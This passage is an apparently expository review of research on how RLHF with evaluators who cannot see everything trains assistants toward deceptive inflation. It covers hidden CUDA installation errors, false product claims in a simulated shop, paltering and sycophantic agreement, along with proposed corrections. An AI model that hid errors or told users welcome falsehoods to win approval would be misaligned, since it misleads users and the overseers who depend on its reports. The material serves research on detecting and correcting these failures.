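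If each course of behaviour always produces the same log, and two different courses produce identical logs, then some nonzero change meets the first condition. The algorithm can recover the return only if no such change also meets the second condition. Random errors in the log do less damage than omissions. If the logs are noisy and the evaluator reasons correctly about the noise, the comparisons determine the return except under some special patterns of noise.

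### Why the correction works for NumPy but not for CUDA

In the NumPy example, a log that shows only Python means either a quiet success or no attempt. Every other log has a single explanation, and together those logs resolve the ambiguity. An empty log is worth 1 more than a log showing only a failed NumPy installation, so a visible failure lowers the value by 1. The algorithm can therefore find the value of stopping after Python by adding 1 to the value of Python followed by a visible failure. With trust t = 0.9, the evaluator rates the ambiguous log 4.5 higher than stopping after Python, so a quiet success must add 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, which is the true figure. The calculation fails only if t = 0, because the evaluator then never credits the assistant with a quiet success, and the feedback contains no information about its value.

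The feedback is less informative in the CUDA example. Successes with and without error suppression look identical in the log, so the feedback determines only their average value. Lang and colleagues point out that a return function could assign an enormous value to success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low one to ordinary success, and still fit every choice the evaluator makes. An assistant that maximized this function would suppress errors every time.

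The same algebra also cannot distinguish the value of stopping after the drivers from that of hiding a failed CUDA installation. At r = 1 and h = 0.5 these are worth 1 and −5, but they produce the same log, which the evaluator values at −2. Values of −2 for both would fit the feedback equally well. In the NumPy example, the completely empty log helped to resolve a similar ambiguity. Here it does not, because the empty log could also conceal a failure and the example assumes that the evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs. A visible failure is worth −4 in either case, so under the false values, hiding a failure, at −2, is better than reporting it.

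Telling the evaluator what happened would prevent this, but knowing exactly how suspicious they are does not. One comparison in which the evaluator knows that the assistant hid an error would determine how much they mind concealment. Lang and colleagues mention a mixture in which evaluators see everything in a few expensive comparisons and only the log in the rest.

### The correction in simulation

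Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training in the four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. They again used a formula as the evaluator, and they gave the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. Each pair of numbers below gives the true return and then the observed return, at r = 1.

| Setting | After ordinary RLHF | After belief-aware training | Belief-aware choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | 3 / 4.5 | 3 / 4.5 | Install, errors hidden |
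| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | −2.5 / −2.5 | 1 / −4.4 | Stop after drivers (best) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.9 | 0 / 4.5 | 2 / 1.75 | Install, normal logging (best) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.1 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 2 / −0.25 | Install, normal logging (best) |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of four settings. The theory predicts the NumPy results, since no ambiguity remains there. In the second CUDA setting the ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also report a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, so a partial correction may not be an improvement.

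In all three successes, the evaluator prefers the uncorrected assistant to the corrected one. This is unavoidable because ordinary RLHF already finds the policy that looks best to the evaluator. A company that tested the correction by asking the same evaluators which assistant they preferred would keep the worse one.

### Getting the beliefs wrong

Outside a simulation, someone has to estimate what evaluators believe. The earlier example of a false claim shows what can go wrong. Let q be the evaluator's probability that the user's claim is true, and D how much more a right answer is worth to them than a wrong one. Agreeing then looks better than correcting by

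(2q − 1) · D.

With q = 0.8 and D = 1, the evaluator favours agreement by 0.6. An algorithm given the correct q can divide this by 2q − 1, which is also 0.6, to recover D = 1. The positive value means that the evaluator values right answers, so the assistant should correct the user. If the algorithm uses q = 0.9 instead, it gets D = 0.75, which is a little low but leads to the same behaviour. Using q = 0.6 gives D = 3, and using q = 0.4 gives D = −3, which wrongly implies that the evaluator prefers wrong answers.

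Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues shows that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the evaluator's assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, and therefore in the estimated value of every policy. The constant of proportionality can be large if the evaluator's beliefs nearly leave an ambiguity, as they do here when q is near 0.5.

We can't infer q from the choices alone, because q = 0.2 with D = −1 would produce the same preference. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), who showed more generally that we can't learn both how people choose and what they value from their behaviour without further assumptions. If the evaluator also enjoys agreement for its own sake, this adds a fixed amount to the preference, which could account for all of it at a single value of q. Comparisons at several values of q would show how much of the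 preference comes from enjoyment, because an evaluator who thinks the claim is as likely true as false would have no other reason to favour agreement.

Even a perfect estimate of D would not tell a real assistant which claims are false, since it may share the evaluator's mistake.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. This avoids specifying a probability for every sequence of states that could have produced a log, which would be infeasible in any realistic setting and isn't how people form beliefs. An evaluator's values are weights on the features, and their scores come from applying the weights to the features they believe are present. Given those beliefs, an algorithm can work out the weights from the scores and then apply them to the features that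 are actually present.

In one of their examples, the evaluator reads four blocks of code in full and overlooks a vulnerability in one. If they notice no vulnerability in any of the four, their scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback. Adding one block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose this block scores −3, and the block with the overlooked vulnerability scores 5 and seems otherwise identical. A vulnerability must then lower a block's value by 8, so the block with the overlooked one is really worth −3 too. The evaluator still overlooks the vulnerability, but the algorithm corrects for it. By the same reasoning, evaluators who miss most instances of sycophancy could still train an assistant out of it, as long as they catch some and the algorithm can identify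 which ones.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. Since nobody knows an evaluator's exact features, they require only a model that covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any values the true model allows, it can reproduce both the true returns and the evaluator's scores. If a covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the scores yield the true returns.

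There is a trade-off between covering and completeness, because a model flexible enough to cover many possible evaluators leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. The paper gives the example of a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator views the grid from below and so cannot tell one row from the other. A model that lets mirror-image positions have different values is ambiguous. Requiring them to have equal values removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers an evaluator who doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored.

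Lang and Forré propose building the covering model in practice from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. This would work if a linear map could translate the foundation model's internal features into the evaluator's, including what the evaluator believes on seeing a given observation. They find this plausible because of research on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity linearly onto concepts that people can interpret. That research is better evidence that a linear map could recover evaluators' concepts than that it could recover their beliefs, since the foundation model would also have to represent evaluators' mistakes. Lang and Forré present the idea as preliminary and their paper as theoretical, and the simulations in the table don't test the idea because they used no human evaluators and no language model.

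### Hiding information for someone's benefit

A different approach treats the person and the assistant as partners in an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and the assistant has to find out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the world.

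Such an assistant may reveal errors rather than hide them. In one example, it works on a remote machine with logging switched off, where an attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With a log, they can run it only when the installation worked, which gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging back on.

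Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant should sometimes obstruct a person's view, even when it shares that person's goals. They count an action as interference if some other action would have had the same effects and left the person better informed. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it has no way to say so, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides a true fact, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because everything on it works. When Emmons and colleagues judge interference in this way, over whole policies rather than single actions, they find that there is always a best solution that avoids it.

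That result assumes a person who also plays the best strategy, but real people may simply pick the option they like. In another example, a person chooses between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors. The assistant makes one of them look as if it specializes in graphics chips, because the person's choice will then reveal a preference that the assistant needs for later decisions. This interference does mislead the person, and it leaves them slightly worse off now but benefits them more later. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if the person can tell it what they prefer.

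The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, where the wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. If the person chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with b = 1, they pick the better setting 73% of the time when they know it is worth 1, and 98% of the time when they expect it to be worth 4. They earn 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary's advantage is small and depends on the assumption that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake.

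Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which an assistant could hide some of five products before a person chose one. Each product's value was the sum of two qualities. Only the person could see the first, and only the assistant could see the second, though just for some of the products. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid. The more the assistant knew, the more it gained by hiding products, until hiding more destroyed too much of what the person knew. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which let it make the choice itself.

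Missing information is therefore not enough to show that an assistant's goals differ from the person's. In the first CUDA setting, hiding errors counts against the assistant because it lowered the true return, but an investigator who noticed only the missing messages would not know this. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" partly because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about what it may have hidden. However, their results concern ideal assistants and are not evidence that trained assistants withhold information for such good reasons.

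The benign explanations are also weaker for sycophancy in a chat, where the assistant can tell the user that a claim is false. Emmons and colleagues caution that communication takes effort and sometimes fails, which might justify leaving out details but would rarely justify endorsing a false claim.

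## An evaluator who must predict the outcome

In the terminal examples, the evaluator does not know what the assistant did. Someone who asks for advice can read the whole answer but may still be unable to rate it, because its value depends on what happens when they act on it. A recommendation to buy a particular television is good if the television suits the buyer, but users usually give feedback at the end of the conversation, before they have bought anything. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) models this situation and tests the model in a simulated shop.

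### Foresight and hindsight value

A conversation leaves the user in some state of mind z, which includes what they now believe about their options. They then take an action a, such as buying option A, which leads to an outcome o with utility u(o). The paper allows a long series of actions and outcomes, but a single one is enough to show the idea. The foresight value is what the user expects when the conversation ends:

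foresight(z) = Σ π(a | z) · P(o | a, z) · u(o).

The hindsight value is what they actually get, on average:

hindsight(z) = Σ π(a | z) · T(o | a) · u(o).

Both sums run over all actions and outcomes. π(a | z) is the probability that the user takes action a, P is the user's predicted probability of the outcome, and T is its real probability.

The assistant influences z, which affects the foresight value through both what the user does and what outcome they expect. Optimistic talk can therefore raise the foresight value by changing P, however poor the options are. It can't change T, because a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant said about it. The assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better action.

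Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant admits that none is suitable, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant says that option A has 8K resolution and the customer becomes 90% sure of this, they buy it. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. The lie therefore scores 0.8 higher than the truth if the customer gives feedback immediately, but 1 lower if they give it after delivery.

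Immediate feedback also rewards overselling a good product. If option A really has 8K resolution, a cautious answer that leaves the customer 70% sure has a foresight value of 0.4, and a confident one that leaves them 90% sure has a foresight value of 0.8. The customer buys the same television either way, so the overselling is harmless here.

The lie is a case of deceptive inflation if we count the purchase and delivery as states that the evaluator has not yet seen. Liang and colleagues stress that, unlike in Lang and colleagues' model, the misled person goes on to act. Hiding an installation error harms the evaluator because they dislike concealment, whereas a customer who believes a false claim about a television loses the money they paid for it.

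Predictions may also affect feedback on things other than purchase advice. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who judge an unfinished piece of behaviour already consider where it will lead and what the alternatives were, and that training methods should interpret their preferences accordingly. Interpreting preferences this way would not be enough for purchase advice, because the assistant has shaped the customer's expectations.

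### What the theorem assumes

Waiting for every consequence of a piece of advice would take forever, so Liang and colleagues ask how long an evaluator has to wait. Their theorem, in the paper's appendix, assumes that the reward at each step stays between fixed limits r_min and r_max, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. The evaluator chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule and judges correctly how well things have gone so far. If they have seen N steps of the outcome, the difference in value between two courses of events can then be wrong by at most

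γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

This bound shrinks exponentially as N grows, so the evaluator's choice probabilities approach those of someone who has seen everything. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 6.3 after 10 steps, which guarantees very little, and 0.09 after 50.

Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0. But the theorem only bounds the error from leaving out later events. It does not include an evaluator whose predictions the assistant has inflated, so the argument against immediate feedback depends on the two definitions, not the theorem.

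Letting people make bad purchases to collect training data would be costly and ethically doubtful, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulator does not have to be very accurate to remove the reward for optimistic claims, as long as its outcomes do not depend on those claims. But the theorem has no term for the simulator's errors, and training on wrong outcomes would teach the assistant to give bad advice for a different reason.

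### The simulated shop

In each scenario, a customer chooses among three versions of a product, such as a television or a refrigerator. The customer needs one particular feature and in some scenarios also wants the lowest price. Each version has eight attributes that only the assistant can see, and the assistant's list marks some of them as unspecified. Customers usually see the prices, but in some scenarios only the assistant does.

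Utility follows the scale in the television example, except when price matters. The utility of a suitable purchase is then the price of the cheapest suitable version divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small open models, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three similar tasks, which were shopping, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses. In each shopping comparison, a simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the one that had served them better. Under immediate feedback, the customer chose right after the conversations, while under hindsight feedback they first decided what to buy and learned whether it had the feature they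 needed.

The table shows Llama-2-7b's final results in the shopping task. Liang and colleagues rescaled the satisfaction ratings from a range of 1 to 5 to a range of −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model on newly generated answers scored by a reward model.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
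| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Immediate feedback drove satisfaction almost to its maximum and utility well below zero. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility (−1), so after PPO at least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. They would have done better to ignore the assistant and buy nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction but made utility positive. Even perfect advice would have left average utility below 1, because some shops stocked nothing suitable.

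The simulated customers were told to give the lowest rating for misleading information and the highest for accurate information. Telling evaluators to value accuracy evidently does little if they can't check it. The formal model predicts this result, but a simple bias in Llama-3.1-70B toward affirmative answers would also produce it.

### Real customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited people online to use the trained assistants. Each person worked through one shopping scenario and rated the assistant, some before and some after learning what they had bought.

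| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned the outcome. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, their initial ratings had no significant correlation with utility. This is good evidence for half of the model, since real people who had to predict the outcome could not tell bad advice from good.

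The human study gives much weaker support for the other half, that false good news earns a higher rating. The two immediate ratings differ by 0.05, which is negligible when individual ratings vary by about a point. On the same five-point scale, the simulated customers' ratings after PPO come to about 4.9 and 3.8. The scenarios differ, so the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that simulated customers rewarded false claims far more strongly than people would have. Training on feedback from these people would have done little to favor either assistant.

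Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer they used in place of human evaluators with real people in ten training scenarios, each with 30 participants. It always preferred the same shop as the majority and made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. More importantly, a majority vote shows which answer people prefer but not how strongly, and the strength of the preference determines how much training changes the model.

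### Beyond the shop

The assistants trained in the shop also took general tests of truthfulness. On HaluEval, where a model has to say whether an answer contains made-up information, Llama-3-8b scored 57% on question answering before this training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback. On summaries, it scored 58%, 51% and 60%. *RLHS* (2026), the conference version of the paper, reports that hindsight training also did consistently better on TruthfulQA and TrustLLM. TrustLLM includes a test of how much answers shift when the user states a different preference.

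Training on shopping conversations changed these scores, which is notable in itself. But guessing on a yes/no test gets about half the answers right, so the original model was barely competent at the HaluEval task and had little ability to lose. Failing to recognise a made-up answer is also a different fault from telling a customer something the assistant has reason to doubt.

### False claims before and after training

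The same group measured that second fault directly in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The group turned 1,200 shop scenarios into 3,600 by varying whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or didn't know either way. They then counted how often the assistant said that the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate feedback.

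| What the assistant knew | Llama-3-8b, before → after | Llama-2-7b, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

After training, both models told most customers that the cheapest product was suitable, whatever they knew about it. The formula for penalized training gives a rough prediction of this effect. Customers can't check the claim, so it should earn about the same reward whether it is true or false, and training should multiply the odds of making it by about the same factor whatever the assistant knows. For Llama-3-8b, the factors are about 6 when the product has the feature, 21 when the assistant knows nothing and 16 when the product lacks it. They differ, perhaps because what the assistant would otherwise have said varies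 between conditions, but training greatly increased the odds of the claim in all three.

The result also depends on the base policy, as in the CUDA example. If an assistant called unsuitable products suitable only 0.1% of the time, multiplying the odds of this by 16 would raise the rate to 1.6%.

### An index of indifference

An assistant may say something false because it is mistaken. To separate this from indifference, *Machine Bullshit* compares what the assistant tells the customer with what it answers when asked privately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product has the feature. Let p be the probability the model gives to "yes" in private, and let y be 1 if it tells the customer yes and 0 if it tells them no. The Bullshit Index is

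BI = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ_p · √(q(1 − q)),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average of p when the claim is yes and when it is no, σ_p is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of claims that are yes. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation between p and y.

Take four products for which p is 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If the assistant says yes to the first two and no to the others, then μ₁ − μ₀ is 0.8, σ_p is 0.4, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says yes to only the first and third, the averages are equal and the index is 1. An assistant that always said the opposite of what it believed would also get 0, because its answers would still depend on its beliefs. The index is undefined for an assistant that says yes to everything, and this training produces an assistant close to that.

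The index rose by 0.285 after training on immediate feedback (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting what it believed, rather than more confused about the products. They acknowledge that the probability of a model's first word is an imperfect measure of its belief.

The index is less informative where beliefs hardly vary. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored 0.952 and 0.987 on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants recommend products or give expert advice. That analysis used only scenarios with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund, and asked whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that recognised the drawback every time would have nearly the same p throughout, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the assistant were fairly candid. (The paper prints correlations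 of −0.48 and −0.13 beside these scores. The formula requires values a tenth as large, so this is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

### Misleading without lying

Some of the trained assistants' answers misled customers without stating anything false. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. The original Llama-3-8b recommended a suitable one at $302. The trained version had no information about the filter type of a $268 vacuum but recommended it as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". It also praised the $302 vacuum but did not mention that this vacuum definitely had a HEPA filter.

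*Machine Bullshit* calls this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after training and unsupported claims by 55.6%, according to an AI judge. In a regression of customers' utility on the kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The loss associated with unsupported claims stayed just over 0.5. An evaluator who checked each sentence for errors would therefore miss the most damaging answers.

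These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because people disagree about what is misleading. When 1,200 participants labelled answers from BullshitEval, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the majority on 70% to 90% of answers, depending on the category.

The increases were also much smaller outside the shop. Each kind of misleading language became 8% to 10% more frequent on BullshitEval and 4% to 10% more frequent on political questions. The shop is close to a worst case, because only the assistant can see the features and the customer always most welcomes a yes about the cheapest product. The models behind the smaller figures were trained only in the shop, so those figures show how far the behavior spreads to other settings, not what training on investment advice or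 politics would produce.

### Where hindsight falls short

Hindsight shows the customer the outcome of the choice they made, but not the outcomes of the alternatives. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Two models had such racks, one at $950 and one at $770. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, and hindsight would have confirmed that it had the racks. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which they note might still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. Showing the customer every hidden attribute would fix the problem, but real buyers seldom learn that much.

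The theorem's assumption that people judge past outcomes correctly can also fail. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use an AI assistant in everyday life, found users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". It also found users who acted on false beliefs the assistant had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most users in this second group expressed continued belief rather than regret. Some may have felt regret without telling the assistant, but a user who still holds the false belief would rate the assistant highly in hindsight too. Hindsight corrects errors that the outcome exposes, such as a missing feature, but many of the beliefs a sycophantic assistant might confirm are not exposed this way.

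### Good news and agreement

The customers in the shop state a wish, and the assistant tells them that it has come true. This is good news but not agreement, because the customers have expressed no opinion. When a user is hopeful about a plan, an assistant that praises it both raises their expectations and agrees with them. The model therefore predicts sycophancy about business ideas, investments and other plans whose results come later.

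Raising foresight value and agreeing with the user require different responses when the user is pessimistic. If someone believes that a plan is certain to fail, the assistant raises foresight value by contradicting them, whether the plan is good or hopeless. Training on immediate feedback should then produce reassurance, whereas an evaluator who simply liked agreement would reward the assistant for sharing the user's pessimism. The model predicts that training won't push the assistant toward the user's answer on a question that affects nothing the user expects or plans to do, such as the date of a battle.

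BullshitEval includes some leading questions, such as whether an investment fund's risks "aren't really a concern", but in that example agreeing with the user also means giving good news. Having users who expect the worst ask the same questions would show whether training had taught the assistant to agree or to reassure. The reported increases also combine results from the leading questions with those from five other kinds of question.

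## An evaluator who favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy directly. They start from comparisons in which evaluators tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, for whatever reason, and work out when training on those comparisons makes an assistant agree with users' false claims more often than the base policy did.

### When training raises agreement

Take one prompt that contains a false claim, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. By the formula for penalized training, the agreement rate afterwards is E(A · w) / Z. Here w = exp(β · r) is the weight of an answer with learned reward r, Z is the average weight, and E is an average over the base policy's answers. The rate before training was E(A). Since Z = E(w), subtracting one from the other gives

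change in agreement = [E(A · w) − E(A) · E(w)] / Z = Cov(A, w) / Z.

Z is always positive, so training raises agreement exactly when agreement and exp(β · r) have a positive covariance under the base policy. This means that the base policy's agreeing answers must have a higher average weight than its corrections. The identity also holds for any other behaviour that one can score, such as length or flattery.

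It becomes simpler when every answer either agrees or corrects. Let a be the base rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in agreement = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

which is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

The reward tilt is the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers to the same prompt. If rewards do not vary within either group, m₁/m₀ equals exp(β · tilt). The table gives the agreement rate after training when the tilt is 1.

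| Base agreement | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a(1 − a) is close to zero when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user thinks, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds under weak optimization pressure, but a base rate of 1% rises to 17% at β = 3 and 60% at β = 5.

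When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change in agreement is approximately

β · a(1 − a) · tilt.

For a base rate of 30%, a tilt of 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a rise of 2.1 percentage points, which matches the exact formula. Under weak pressure, the sign of the tilt is enough to predict the direction of the change on a given prompt. The theorem guarantees this for every β below some threshold, but it does not give the threshold or establish whether real training stays below it.

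Best-of-N selection obeys a similar rule, except that it depends on how answers rank rather than on how much reward they get. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Leaving ties aside, the result is

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

Doubling every reward would not change the result of best-of-N, but in penalized training it would have the same effect as doubling β. Best-of-N experiments can therefore show which kind of answer ranks higher, but not how large the tilt is.

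### Rare answers with extreme rewards

Under strong pressure, the sign of the tilt can give the wrong prediction, because exponential weights grow so fast that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% are so well put that they have a reward of 5. The average correction scores 0.05, so the tilt is 0.95 in favour of agreement. From a base rate of 30%, training raises agreement to 39% at β = 0.5. The rate is only 32% at β = 1, and it falls to 1.4% at β = 2 because nearly all the answers are now well-put corrections. Best-of-N follows the same pattern. Best-of-4 seldom draws one of these corrections and raises agreement to 74%, while best-of-500 nearly always draws one and lowers agreement to 3%.

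Conversely, a reward model may favour corrections on average but give extremely high scores to a few charming, agreeable answers, in which case strong optimization would increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues plotted the rewards of sampled answers for three prompts and found the distributions skewed to varying degrees. A measured average therefore does not reliably predict the effect of strong optimization.

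### From comparisons to reward tilt

The reward model gets its scores from evaluators' choices. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference between two answers' learned rewards should equal the log-odds of evaluators picking one over the other, ln[P / (1 − P)]. Shapira and colleagues take every possible pair of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that the agreeing one wins:

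B = E( ln[ P(agreeing over correcting) / P(correcting over agreeing) ] ).

They call this the mixed-pair bias statistic. B equals the tilt when evaluators follow the rule and the data is unlimited. For example, if evaluators picked each agreeing answer over each correction 73% of the time, B would be 1, which is the tilt in the table above. B does not use comparisons between two agreeing answers or between two corrections.

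B can be negative even when evaluators usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% support the user's claim with an obviously invented source and win only 1% of the time. Overall, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. A 60% chance of winning has log-odds of only 0.41, while a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.6, so B is −0.09 and the learned reward slightly favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority for agreement is. A survey reporting that most people chose the sycophantic answer therefore does not establish even the sign of the tilt.

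Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry rule at all. The paper constructs a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. It also proves a bound for such cases. If the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

tilt ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

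With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 5 percentage points, the last term is 0.56, so evaluators would have to prefer agreement about 64% of the time on every mixed pair to guarantee a positive tilt.

### Mistaken belief or a taste for agreement

The statistic B describes a bias in evaluators' choices but not the thinking behind them. A small example, which is not from the paper, connects B to partial observability by adding a preference for agreement to the earlier case of an evaluator who may believe a user's false claim.

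Suppose a rater gives the claim probability p of being true, values a right answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and adds a bonus c for agreeing with the user. Agreement then looks worth p + c and correction looks worth 1 − p, so the agreeing answer looks better when

2p − 1 + c > 0.

If the rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with b = 1, the left-hand side is also the tilt.

| Rater | p | c | Tilt |
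|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim, has no taste for agreement | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Doubts the claim, likes agreement | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Knows the claim is false, likes agreement a lot | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Training on any of these raters has the same result. At β = 1, it raises agreement from 30% to 44%.

The believer is the evaluator from the earlier example, and training on their choices produces deceptive inflation. The rater with p = 0 knows that the answer is false and chooses it anyway, so they don't overestimate anything and aren't deceived. If the bonus reflects something they really value, agreement is worth 1.6 to them and correction is worth 1, so RLHF has given them what they want. Users who wanted to know the truth are still worse off.

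Economists have used models of both kinds to explain why news outlets slant their stories. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation*, readers care only about accuracy, which corresponds to c = 0, but are unsure which outlets are good. They rationally think better of an outlet whose reports match what they already believe, so outlets slant their reports to seem reliable. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005), readers instead like to see their beliefs confirmed, which corresponds to a positive c.

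In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) separated concern for accuracy from a taste for confirmation by changing what American voters believed about an outlet's bias and then measuring demand for a newsletter with its articles. Right-wing voters wanted the newsletter much less if they thought the outlet had a left-wing bias, but not if they thought the bias was right-wing. Left-wing voters showed the opposite pattern. Readers who cared only about accuracy should have avoided both kinds of bias, so a taste for confirmation seems to have offset the concern for accuracy when the bias favoured their own side.

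The same approach would work for people who rate an assistant's answers. If experimenters told raters the truth before each comparison, p would fall to 0 and the tilt to c − 1. The believer in the table would then favour correction, with a tilt of −1, while the tilt of the rater who already knew the truth would not change.

Another test would remove the user's claim from the prompt and keep the same two answers. A rater who shares the misconception should still favour the false answer, but a rater who favoured it only because it agreed with the user would no longer have a reason to. Some raters may treat the user's claim as evidence, so the experimenters would also have to ask them for p with and without the claim.

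Studies of how people rate sycophantic assistants have not drawn this distinction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. In separate factual tests under pressure from a simulated user, the accurate version ended with 82% of its answers correct and the sycophantic one with 9%.

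Naveed and Fain caution that this does not mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the versions differed in warmth as well as in agreement. Someone who feels strongly about a policy may also think that an assistant that disagrees is mistaken, which is again the case of high p.

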